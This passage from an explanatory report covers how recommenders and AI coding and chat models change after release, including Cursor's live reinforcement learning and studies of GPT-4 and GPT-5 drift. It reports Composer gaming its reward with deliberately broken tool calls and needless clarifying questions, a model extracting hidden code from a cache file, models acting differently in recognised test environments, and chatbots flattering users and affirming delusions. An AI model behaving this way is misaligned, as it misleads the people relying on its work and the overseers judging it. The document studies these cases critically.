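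4. A training machine takes the example from the queue, works out how the weights should change to make the prediction better, and updates a training copy of the model.
5. At intervals of about a minute, the system sends the embeddings that have changed to the serving copy, which handles users' requests. It sends the dense weights once a day, when traffic is lowest.
6. The serving copy ranks items for the next request, and the user's response goes back into the first queue.

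The last step makes the model's predictions performative, because people can only click on what the model has shown them.

Monolith's serving copy always combines embeddings from the last few minutes with a network that may be a day old. Monolith saves its training weights only once a day, although up to 1,440 one-minute updates can occur between saves. An engineer investigating why a user saw a certain video yesterday afternoon would probably have no copy of the model that selected it, and would have to reconstruct one by replaying the day's clicks.

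Liu and colleagues chose to save the weights daily because losing a day of learning did little harm. In their example, 1,000 machines hold the weights of a service with 15 million daily users, and one machine fails about every ten days. The system then restores that machine's weights from the last saved copy and loses a day's feedback from about 15,000 users. This unintentionally returns those users, in part, to the previous day's system.

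The system also deletes the embeddings of users and items that have been inactive for a set time, so someone who returns after a long break may get the kind of recommendations a new user gets.

To save memory, many recommenders use the same embedding for several users or items, so a click by one user changes predictions for the others who share it. Monolith limits this side effect by giving each user and item its own embedding. On a public set of film ratings, Liu and colleagues found that a model with separate embeddings predicted better than one in which about 8% of user IDs shared an embedding. But all users still share Monolith's dense network, so one user's click can still change predictions for others through the same mechanism that led to applicant A being denied a loan in the earlier example.

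Continuous training makes predictions better. Liu and colleagues simulated it on a week of advertising data, training a model on the first five days and letting it keep learning through the last two. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. The AUC was 79.66% when the model was updated every five hours, 79.78% when it was updated every hour, and 79.80% when it was updated every half hour. A model that stopped learning after the fifth day got about 79.4%. Shortening the interval from five hours to one improved the AUC six times as much as shortening it from one hour to thirty minutes. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The paper does not give the underlying scores for that test, and it is not clear why the gain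 was so much larger than in the simulation.

### Repeated audits of video feeds

People outside a platform can't see its weights change, but they can run a sockpuppet audit, in which they set up automated accounts to watch videos and record what the platform recommends. Repeating the audit a few years later shows whether its findings still hold.

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, partly repeated a mid-2019 study by Hussein and colleagues. In March 2021, each of their accounts played 40 videos promoting one of five conspiracy theories. They scored each video in the search results and recommendations 1 if it promoted the theory, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it debunked it. They expected lower averages than in 2019 because YouTube had promised to reduce misinformation. Instead, the average went from −0.46 to −0.42 for search and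 from −0.07 to −0.04 for recommendations, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Scores for individual topics changed more than the averages, and in opposite directions. For accounts that had watched videos about a faked moon landing, the recommendation score improved from −0.08 to −0.32. For accounts that had watched anti-vaccination videos, it worsened from −0.28 to about zero. On that topic, the top recommended video debunked the theory 77% of the time in 2019, but only 19% in 2021.

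YouTube's algorithm may not have been responsible. The COVID-19 pandemic began between the two rounds, and people uploaded many new videos about vaccines. The results for "chemtrails", the theory that aircraft spray harmful chemicals, changed partly because the singer Lana Del Rey had released a song with the word in its title. The feed also varied between accounts with identical settings, which shared only about 70% of their recommendations in a trial run. Tomlein and colleagues therefore ran ten accounts per topic, whereas the 2019 study had used one run.

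In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the main one, by Boeker and Urman. They began with a null test, in which two new accounts behaved identically. The hashtags on the videos in the two feeds overlapped by about 10% on average, compared with the 35% similarity that Boeker and Urman had reported. Mosnar and colleagues conclude that TikTok's recommendations had become much more varied. That may be right, but the baseline overlap also varied within their own study. In their tests of the effect of location, control accounts in the United States overlapped by 25% to 38%.

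Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator had the largest effect on a feed, but in the 2025 tests, watching some videos for longer seemed to matter most. When accounts did this, their feeds became slightly less similar to those of the control accounts, by 2.06 percentage points if they picked the videos at random and by 1.35 points if they picked them by topic. A second measure, based on the popularity of the recommended videos, showed no consistent effect of personalisation.

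A more serious doubt about following is that TikTok's recommender may never have received many of the follows. After the audit, the researchers used European data protection law to request the accounts' records from TikTok. The records of videos watched were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary users who used only TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared correctly. If many follows never reached the recommender, following would look weak in 2025 even if it mattered as much as before.

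When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their tests within the same two months, the results did not differ significantly, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with the earlier study. But the earlier researchers had not published the videos their accounts saw, so no one can now tell how much of the difference came from new videos and how much from new ranking. An audit of this kind also could not separate ranking changes written by engineers from those learned in training. If TikTok gave more weight to watch time, the feed would look the same whether an engineer or training had set the new weight.

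### Written and learned changes compared

| | Written change | Learned change |
|---|---|---|
| Who specified the behaviour? | An engineer wrote the new rule or value | People chose the data and the goal, and training produced the weights |
| Does the effect stay near its target? | Engineers can limit where a rule applies, but its indirect effects may spread | Often not, because different inputs share weights |
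| Does a record explain it? | The edit contains the new rule | Logs and saved weights can reproduce the change but do not state a rule |
| How often does it happen? | About 13 launches a day at Google in 2023, including layout changes | About once a minute for Monolith's embeddings |
| Can the company reverse it? | Yes, by restoring the old code | Yes, if it saved the old weights |
| Does it depend on earlier outputs? | Indirectly, through tests that count clicks | Directly, when the training data are responses to earlier rankings |

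A change written by an engineer can have effects outside the part of the system it was meant to improve. In the flu case, suggested searches improved Google's search page but probably distorted a health estimate in a different product. In the invented search engine, a higher *w* can reorder the results of any query, whether an engineer or training raised it. But an engineer can restrict a rule to searches about elections and be fairly sure that the results for pancake recipes will stay the same. Training on clicks from election searches may change those results too, unless the developers have kept the relevant weights separate.

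Both kinds of change can be reversed, but reversal has limits. Meta withdrew its emergency measures for the sake of growth, according to employees whose claims Bagchi and colleagues cite, so a company can remove a written change that reduces misinformation as easily as it added it. Companies can withdraw learned changes too, as OpenAI did with a chatbot update in April 2025. In a system like Monolith, though, restoring yesterday's weights discards everything the model learned today, including whatever was useful. Restoring code or weights also doesn't undo the effects on users. Someone who subscribed to a channel because of a bad recommendation is still subscribed afterwards.

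### Search ranking is partly learned too

Google Search is this section's example of changes written by engineers, although part of its ranking comes from clicks. Evidence in the US antitrust case against Google described NavBoost, a system that uses past clicks to adjust rankings. Resoneo's *Google leak* links to a video of an internal Google review of DeepRank, which uses a language model in ranking.

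A single launch, such as DeepRank's, can contain both kinds of change. Engineers write the code that adds a trained model to the ranking system, and colleagues approve the launch at a meeting on a specific date. Training has determined which pages the model ranks highly. The distinction between written and learned applies to the parts of a change, so it makes little sense to call Google Search a written system and a video feed a learned one. Someone investigating a new search result would have to find out which part caused it.

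Clicks also influence the parts that engineers write. Google says that in live experiments it checks whether people click on a new feature or scroll past it. Suppose the engineer at the invented search engine tries *w* at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three groups of users and keeps the value that gets the most clicks. This is a slow form of training in which a person enters the chosen value. If that value is 0.3, the engineer may not know why it did best. Google ran nearly 17,000 live experiments in a year, so some of its settings could well have been chosen this way.

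Engineers' changes and learned changes therefore differ in degree in how much they depend on earlier outputs. In a live experiment, thousands of clicks help decide only whether to launch a change, and reviewers can still reject it. In Monolith, clicks directly set the new values of the weights, and nobody reviews each update. How often changes happen is also a matter of degree, since a company could train its model once a month or launch edits every minute. The same is true of how far the effects spread and how easily engineers can undo them, which depend on how a company builds its system and what it saves.

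The difference in who specified the behaviour is not a matter of degree in the same way. To make a written change, an engineer has to write down the new rule or value, even if a click test picked it. Training requires nobody to write down the rule it produces, so the records differ too. A colleague who opens the engineer's edit can read the new rule there. With a complete log of Monolith's clicks and weights, the colleague could repeat an update but not say what it had done to the ranking. If training adjusts only *w*, the new value is as easy to read as an edit, but learned changes become harder to interpret as the number of weights grows.

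Companies keep better records of changes written by engineers than of changes learned from clicks, but they seldom publish those records, so outsiders get little benefit from them. The public knows that Meta had 63 emergency measures because a US House committee investigated the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the public still doesn't know when most of the measures took effect or exactly what each one did.

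## A code assistant retrained on users' reactions within hours

Recommenders like Monolith already learned from clicks within minutes, but companies that offer language models usually release a new version every few months. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, instead retrained two of its models on the reactions of the programmers using them and released new weights several times a day. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent, meaning it carries out a whole request by reading files, changing code and running commands. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. All the figures for how fast the two models learn and how much they improve are Cursor's own.

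### How Tab learns when to stay silent

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, each action receives a number called a reward, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely.

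Unwanted suggestions are distracting. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jain's simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 30% chance of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is +0.05. That is higher than the zero reward for showing nothing, so training favours showing it. At a 20% chance, the expected reward is −0.05, and training favours showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another part of the code and suggest more there.

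Suppose a programmer opens the same file on two Mondays, with the cursor in the same place. If the model predicts a 30% chance that the programmer will accept its suggestion on the first Monday and a 20% chance on the second, the programmer sees the suggestion only on the first. The prediction may have fallen because programmers stopped using the library in the suggestion, which would be concept drift. Or rejections in very different code may have changed the shared weights, just as applicant A was refused a loan because of B's default.

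In Tab, the same weights that compose a suggestion also determine whether to show it. Its code contains no instruction to stay silent when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Jain contrasts this with GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 used a separate small model to score each suggestion from 11 facts about the situation, and skipped any that scored below 15%. If an engineer raised that cutoff to 20%, the change would be written down. Jain presumes that Tab's model represents the chance of acceptance internally, but nothing in the training requires it to.

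The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative and both models received similar requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had been accepting 25 of every 100 suggestions (an invented figure), rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54. On identical requests, the new model would have made no suggestion in at least a fifth of the places where the old one had made one.

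### Why training needs data from the current checkpoint

Cursor works out how to adjust Tab's weights from a result called the policy gradient theorem. Let *s* be the state of the programmer's code, *a* the action (a particular suggestion, or silence), θ the weights, π(*a* | *s*, θ) the probability that the model takes that action, and *R*(*s*, *a*) the reward. Then

slope of the average reward = average of *R*(*s*, *a*) × slope of log π(*a* | *s*, θ)

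where both slopes measure the effect of small changes to the weights. An accepted suggestion pushes the weights towards making it again, and a rejected one pushes them away from it. Silence has a reward of zero in the simplified version, so it doesn't push the weights at all. If the model stopped making suggestions in some type of code, it would get no reactions there to show that it should start again. Methods of this kind therefore let the model act partly at random, which is another reason why two identical requests can get different results on the same day.

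The average on the right has to cover actions chosen by the current model. Suppose the old checkpoint always offered completion A at some point in a file, and the new one offers completion B half the time. The old records contain no reactions to B, so they can't show how often programmers accept it. Reweighting the records can correct for suggestions that have become more or less common, but Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to collect reactions to suggestions that nobody has seen.

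Cursor can't finish this kind of training before releasing the model, because it uses each release to collect data for the next step. In September 2025, rolling out a checkpoint and gathering that data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At average traffic, Tab would receive 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

Slightly old data can still be usable. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training in which some sessions came from weights a few steps out of date, and several measures to keep that gap small. When training on live users, Cursor tries to use data only, or almost only, from the current checkpoint.

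### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had extended the method from Tab to Composer. Cursor first trains Composer in simulated coding sessions. But a simulated session needs a simulated programmer, and people are much harder to imitate than computers. Training on live use avoids that problem:

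1. Programmers work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond, usually within an hour of an edit. Each cycle collects billions of tokens.
2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast, that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad with what the model produced. He declined to describe the reward in more detail.
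3. The training software calculates new values for all the weights.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for regressions, meaning tasks on which it does worse than before. The tests include CursorBench, a set of problems from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting that chooses a model for the user.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release four or five versions in a day. Cassano said the company was trying to shorten the cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it, because an agent that works alone for hours gets its feedback later.

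Each task provides less information for training in a live session than in simulation. In simulation, the model can attempt a task 16 or 128 times, and the training software can compare the attempts. A programmer's request gets one attempt, so an unhappy reaction might mean that the model did badly or that the task was very hard. Cursor needs large batches of reactions to average out these differences in difficulty. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because a bad attempt wastes the programmer's time.

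Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, number of users or margins of error, and don't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. The improvements are plausible, but an outsider can't tell how much of them might be due to chance.

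### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that earns a better reward without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the commands by which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor was discarding every training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing because Cursor discards the example. Each penalised failure makes a real attempt less likely next time, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, a broken call becomes more likely.

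Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad outcomes. In the invented example, a broken call would now earn −1, so even a poor attempt would be the better choice. The post does not explain how the company noticed the problem.

In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants some questions, since programmers' requests are often ambiguous. But because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, though it doesn't give the new formula. During that period, a programmer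 who repeated a request could have got an edit from one checkpoint and a question from a later one, which Cursor hadn't intended.

The questions can also make the A/B test misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 edits and 80 stay in the code. Ten of the 100 are risky, and only four of those stay. If the model asks questions instead of making the risky edits, 76 out of 90 stay, so the share that stays rises from 80% to 84% even though programmers get four fewer useful edits. Cursor published the drop in Tab's suggestions alongside the acceptance rate, so readers can check for this effect, but it did not report whether the number of edits changed in Composer's A/B test.

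### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward gaming is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real programmers want their work done and are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, then increasing it makes the model better by definition, and each attempt to cheat shows developers a problem to fix.

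The argument depends mostly on that "if", and in both of Cursor's cases the reward did not reflect what users wanted. Programmers presumably noticed when a broken tool call left their task unfinished, but Cursor's software discarded those examples. Someone who got a needless question may have been irritated, but had no bad edit to undo. In the second case, at least, the correction came from staff monitoring rather than from the reward. Live use probably made that monitoring easier, since Cursor's engineers know roughly how often programmers want code edited and could see the rate of edits falling.

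Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulations that might otherwise be mistaken for improvement. While training Composer 2, Cursor's researchers noticed that the model left long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used only the terminal, ignoring its other tools. They added rewards to discourage such habits. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's announcement of the next version, describes an exercise in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache file and extracted part of the missing code from it. Cursor detected this with monitoring software.

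Users can also penalise only the faults they notice before the model is retrained. If Composer writes working code with a security flaw, the programmer may keep it, and it will count as a success in training long before anyone finds the flaw. The thumbs-up ratings OpenAI collected in ChatGPT have the same limitation.

The regression tests are meant to catch problems that the reward misses. CursorBench is fairly realistic. Its requests are typically short (a median of 390 characters) and vague, and they call for substantial changes (a median of 181 lines). Cursor also tests how a model handles ambiguous requests, instructions and interruptions, and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question. A model that had almost stopped editing would do well on that last test. Jackson and colleagues don't specify which of these tests a checkpoint has to pass before release.

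CursorBench would presumably catch a model that never edited anything, but a small decline is harder to detect. If a model makes one attempt at each of 500 tasks and solves about 60%, chance could easily move its score by a point or two. Cursor runs its tasks several times to reduce this noise, but the tests must fit into a five-hour cycle. A loss too small to detect in one release can also recur in the next. Cassano also says that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a simulated environment. Cursor runs its evaluations on a copy of its production software, which should reduce this problem, but the tests still can't include a real programmer's reactions.

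### What customers can find out and control

Customers can't tell from the model's name which checkpoint they are using. In August 2026, Cursor's documentation page *Composer 2.5* gave a single identifier, "composer-2.5", with no checkpoint number or date. That makes it a model alias, a name the provider can keep when it switches to a new version. That month, Cursor still claimed on its product page *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which has the same title as the announcement, that it shipped an improved checkpoint multiple times a day. A programmer who recorded the model's name with each answer would therefore have the same label for many different sets of weights.

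Published scores don't help much either, because Cursor regularly makes its benchmark harder. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench in the technical report and 52.2% on version 3.1 of the benchmark. The model's origin was also unclear at first. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), users discovered that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a Cursor co-founder admitted that not mentioning this in the launch post had been a mistake.

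Even choosing a named version did not always work. In a forum thread from around June 2026, *Setting model to composer 2 in automations always fall back*, a customer reported that they chose Composer 2 for an automated task and saved the setting, but it had changed to Composer 2.5 when they reloaded the page. Cursor's support staff reproduced the problem. The company had marked Composer 2 as deprecated, and its software silently replaced the customer's choice when saving it. Support staff treated this as a bug but offered no workaround.

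Cursor's customers can keep their data out of training by turning on Privacy Mode, according to the company's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. If they leave it off, Cursor may use their code, prompts and editing actions to train its models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, recorded the same rule in September 2026. The policy doesn't mention choosing a checkpoint, so a company that turns on Privacy Mode can still get weights that other people's reactions have changed.

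Cursor does not let customers keep an old checkpoint, but storage is unlikely to be the reason. In Composer 2's simulated training, the changes from one step compressed to a few gigabytes, while the whole model takes up about a terabyte. Running many versions at once would be expensive, however. Customers who stayed on last week's checkpoint would also produce reactions to last week's model, which are the least useful data for live training.

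Since March 2026, Cursor's focus has moved from Composer to Grok. In July it released Grok 4.5, trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, on what Cursor described as trillions of tokens of data from developers' sessions with agents. Training on such records doesn't require updating the model as reactions arrive. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, published in August, describes training on engineering data, model-generated examples and a range of agent tasks, but doesn't mention live reactions. By 4 November the models menu on the company's front page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok. Cursor may have continued the five-hour cycle for Composer, moved it to Grok or dropped it. The product page from August is the latest clear evidence that the cycle was still running.

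### Other companies

Jain called Cursor's approach unusual in 2025, and other companies' public descriptions mostly match only parts of it. Trajectory, the startup that retrains open models on data from its customers' applications, comes closest. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to train the models behind Copilot on personal data unless users opt out, but gives no schedule for retraining. The data company Snowflake, in *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, recommends leaving the weights unchanged and turning users' complaints into written lessons, which are stored for the agent to look up once a person has approved them.

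## Chat models that change under an unchanged name

Cursor's customers had only one name for Composer 2.5, whichever checkpoint was answering them. Developers who build on the large general-purpose chat models can usually choose between an alias, like Cursor's, and a dated version. Their software names one or the other in each request it sends to the model through an API (application programming interface). A dated version is supposed to keep the same weights for as long as the provider offers it.

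### What the names promise

OpenAI has usually put the date in the name of a model version. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when the alias "gpt-4o" had begun to point to "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The reply gave a table of aliases and the versions behind them, but not the date of the switch.

When an alias moves to a new version of a model, developers can sometimes keep using the old one. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved "gpt-realtime-mini", a speech model, to a December 2025 version on 13 January 2026, and gave the dated name of the October version for anyone who still needed it. Another alias, "chat-latest", follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and updated it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. None of these announcements gives a dated name for the old or the new version,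 and OpenAI recommends other models for finished products. Models in the ChatGPT app can also change under the same name. On 28 May, OpenAI updated the model it called GPT-5.5 Instant and kept the name.

Before the 4.6 generation of Claude models, Anthropic used dated names such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" for fixed versions and undated names such as "claude-sonnet-4-5" as aliases for the newest version. It typically moved these aliases to a new version within a week of the version's release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview* from 2025. Names since the 4.6 generation have no date, but Anthropic calls it a common misconception that a name like "claude-sonnet-4-6" can move to new weights. Readers therefore cannot tell from the names alone that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is not.

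Even a fixed version can give different outputs if the provider changes the software around it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. The names stayed the same, but OpenAI advised developers who send images to rerun their tests. In February, it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said that the weights were unchanged. Even with the same weights, new serving software can change how numbers are rounded during computation, which can occasionally change an answer.

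Fixed versions are also eventually retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants such as the chat aliases, and perhaps only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to act faster for safety or legal compliance. The alias "gpt-5" and the dated version "gpt-5-2025-08-07" are both due to shut down on 11 December 2026, so developers who chose the dated name could delay a change of model but not avoid it. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down two dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It gave only three months' notice, although both appear to be generally available models, and its page gives no reason. Some customers may be able to keep an old model longer by paying for dedicated capacity.

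### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Much of the later work on this problem builds on *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on eight tasks. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts, kept the default system prompt, and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit sampling noise.

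| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion survey, answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | up about 2 points |
| Code that runs exactly as given | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
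| Questions needing several searches, exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles, exact match | about 25% | 27.4% | up about 2 points |

The best-known result involved prime numbers. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told it to think step by step before answering yes or no. In March, its answers averaged 638 characters and typically listed the possible divisors. In June, they averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]", and GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite (not prime). It still scored about 50% because half of the numbers were composite.

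Most of the fall seems to come from GPT-4 no longer writing out its steps. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March, so writing out the steps had added about 24 points. In June the instruction made almost no difference (51.0% without it, 51.1% with it). GPT-3.5 changed in the other direction. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the opposite conclusion, which the scoring counted as wrong. By June it usually reasoned before answering.

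### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

Many readers took the study's first version, from July 2023, as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A model gets its abilities from pre-training, the first stage of training, which is so expensive that companies don't repeat it for the same model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it affects which of those abilities appear in response to a given prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected GPT-4's behaviour to vary a lot between versions and its abilities to vary much less, and thought the study's evidence fitted this.

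The code test supports them. Chen and colleagues had asked for code only and submitted each answer unedited to LeetCode, a website that checks solutions to programming problems. The June version of GPT-4 put marks around its code to format it for display in a chat window. These marks stopped the code from running, so the answers failed. In the revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and scored the code again. The March version of GPT-4 now solved 52% of the 50 problems and the June version solved 70%, so its code had probably improved.

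The choice of test numbers was a more serious problem. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all prime, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. But the test would have given 100% to a model that called every number prime and zero to one that called every number composite. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, they found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. In one March answer, it listed all the divisors it needed to check and then said that none of them worked, without doing any of the divisions.

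Chen and colleagues responded by adding 500 composite numbers, which changed the figures to 84.0% and 51.1%. A model that always guessed "prime" would now score only 50%. But they drew the new numbers at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. Someone who knew only to call those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test.

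GPT-4 may not have followed that rule, since other mixtures of right and wrong answers also add up to 84%. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its March answers by hand and thought the logic mostly sound. But their examples fit the rule quite well. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 as even and 9175 as divisible by 5, but it called 4323 prime after wrongly ruling out 3 as a divisor (3 × 1441 = 4323). The revised test shows that GPT-4's answer depended on the number in March but hardly did in June. It is weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever recognise large primes.

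The "happy numbers" test, also new in the revision, is harder to dismiss as guessing. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2%, and its answers shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. In March it had scored 27.0% when the prompt didn't ask for steps, so 35.2% is roughly what we would expect from a model that no longer writes them. GPT-4 may still have had the ability. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summed up the findings as no evidence of lost capability, and said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. But neither side found a prompt that restored the March accuracy on this task.

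A researcher asking whether fine-tuning destroys skills needs to separate ability from behaviour. The distinction matters less to a company whose software runs GPT-4's code automatically, because the code would have failed in June either way. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is little comfort to users that an ability still exists if their old prompts no longer produce it. Changes in formatting can also make a model look better than before. On the questions that needed several searches, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer in March but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read, so part of its rise from 1.2% to 37.8% may have little to do with finding better answers.

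### The null test

On the opinion survey, GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of the 1,506 questions on both dates, but 27% of its answers changed between March and June. Some would have changed anyway because of sampling and other noise, so Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to find out how many. The two March runs differed on 2.8% of the questions and the two June runs on 7.0%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls these figures the closest published counterpart of his null test.

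The two rates also show how much of the 27% is noise. For one question, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the March version gives answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) the same for June. If the runs are independent, then

disagreement between March and June = average of the two self-disagreement rates + ½ Σ (*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*))²

where the sum covers all possible answers. The last term is zero only if both versions give every answer with the same probability. Suppose the March version always picks A, and the June version picks A half the time and B half the time. They disagree in 50% of comparisons. The self-disagreement rates are 0% and 50%, which average 25%, and the last term supplies the other 25%.

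The formula also holds for averages over many questions. For GPT-3.5, the self-disagreement rates average 4.9%, so about 22 of the 27 points are real change. With 1,506 questions, chance could easily move the 27% by a point or two, but not by 20.

Chen and colleagues published self-disagreement rates only for GPT-3.5 and only for this survey. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points and 12.2% of its answers changed. There was no null test to show how many of those answers would have changed between two runs of the same version. The survey rates can't simply be applied to the exam, because noise depends on the model and the task. Even for GPT-3.5 on the same survey questions, the March and June rates differed by a factor of 2.5.

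Null tests have become more necessary since then, because researchers can't always reduce the randomness in a model's answers. OpenAI doesn't let developers set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, so anyone comparing two of its answers has to repeat the question often enough to measure that randomness.

### One alias, two months apart

Chen and colleagues could at least request each version by date. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI provided so that developers could try the model used in ChatGPT.

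The study used Spiral-Bench, a benchmark in which another language model, Kimi K2, plays the user. Each conversation starts from a prompt about, for example, vaccines or delusions of grandeur, and runs for 20 turns. Graders look for four kinds of good behaviour in each reply, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rate the strength of each from 1 to 3.

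Sam Paech, the benchmark's creator and a co-author of the study, had run it in mid-August 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues ran it again in early October and compared the results on the 14 starting prompts shared by both runs. In August, bad behaviour outweighed good behaviour by roughly ten to one. In October, good behaviour outweighed bad by about the same ratio, although the model's name had not changed.

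Neither run included a null test, and small differences early in a 20-turn conversation can grow. Fourteen conversations would be too few to establish a modest change, but the ratio changed by a factor of about 100, which is very unlikely to be noise alone. An older model, tested under the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", scored roughly the same on both dates. If the October test had been set up or graded differently enough to reverse the result for GPT-5, the older model's scores would probably have changed too. OpenAI had probably changed the model behind the GPT-5 alias, or something around it, though the study can't show what.

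Results from the alias also didn't reliably show how the ChatGPT app behaved. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants hold the same kind of conversations in the app, copying each message across by hand. Through the API, GPT-4o showed almost twice as much bad behaviour as in the app and suggested outside help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than in the app. Nobody had run the test in the app in August, so we can't infer how much the app improved between August and October from the improvement in the alias.

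Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" when a company can change the model the next day. That goes too far for models with fixed versions, since a test of a fixed version still describes that version. The criticism is fairer for the app, where users can't choose a dated version.

### Thirty days of the same questions

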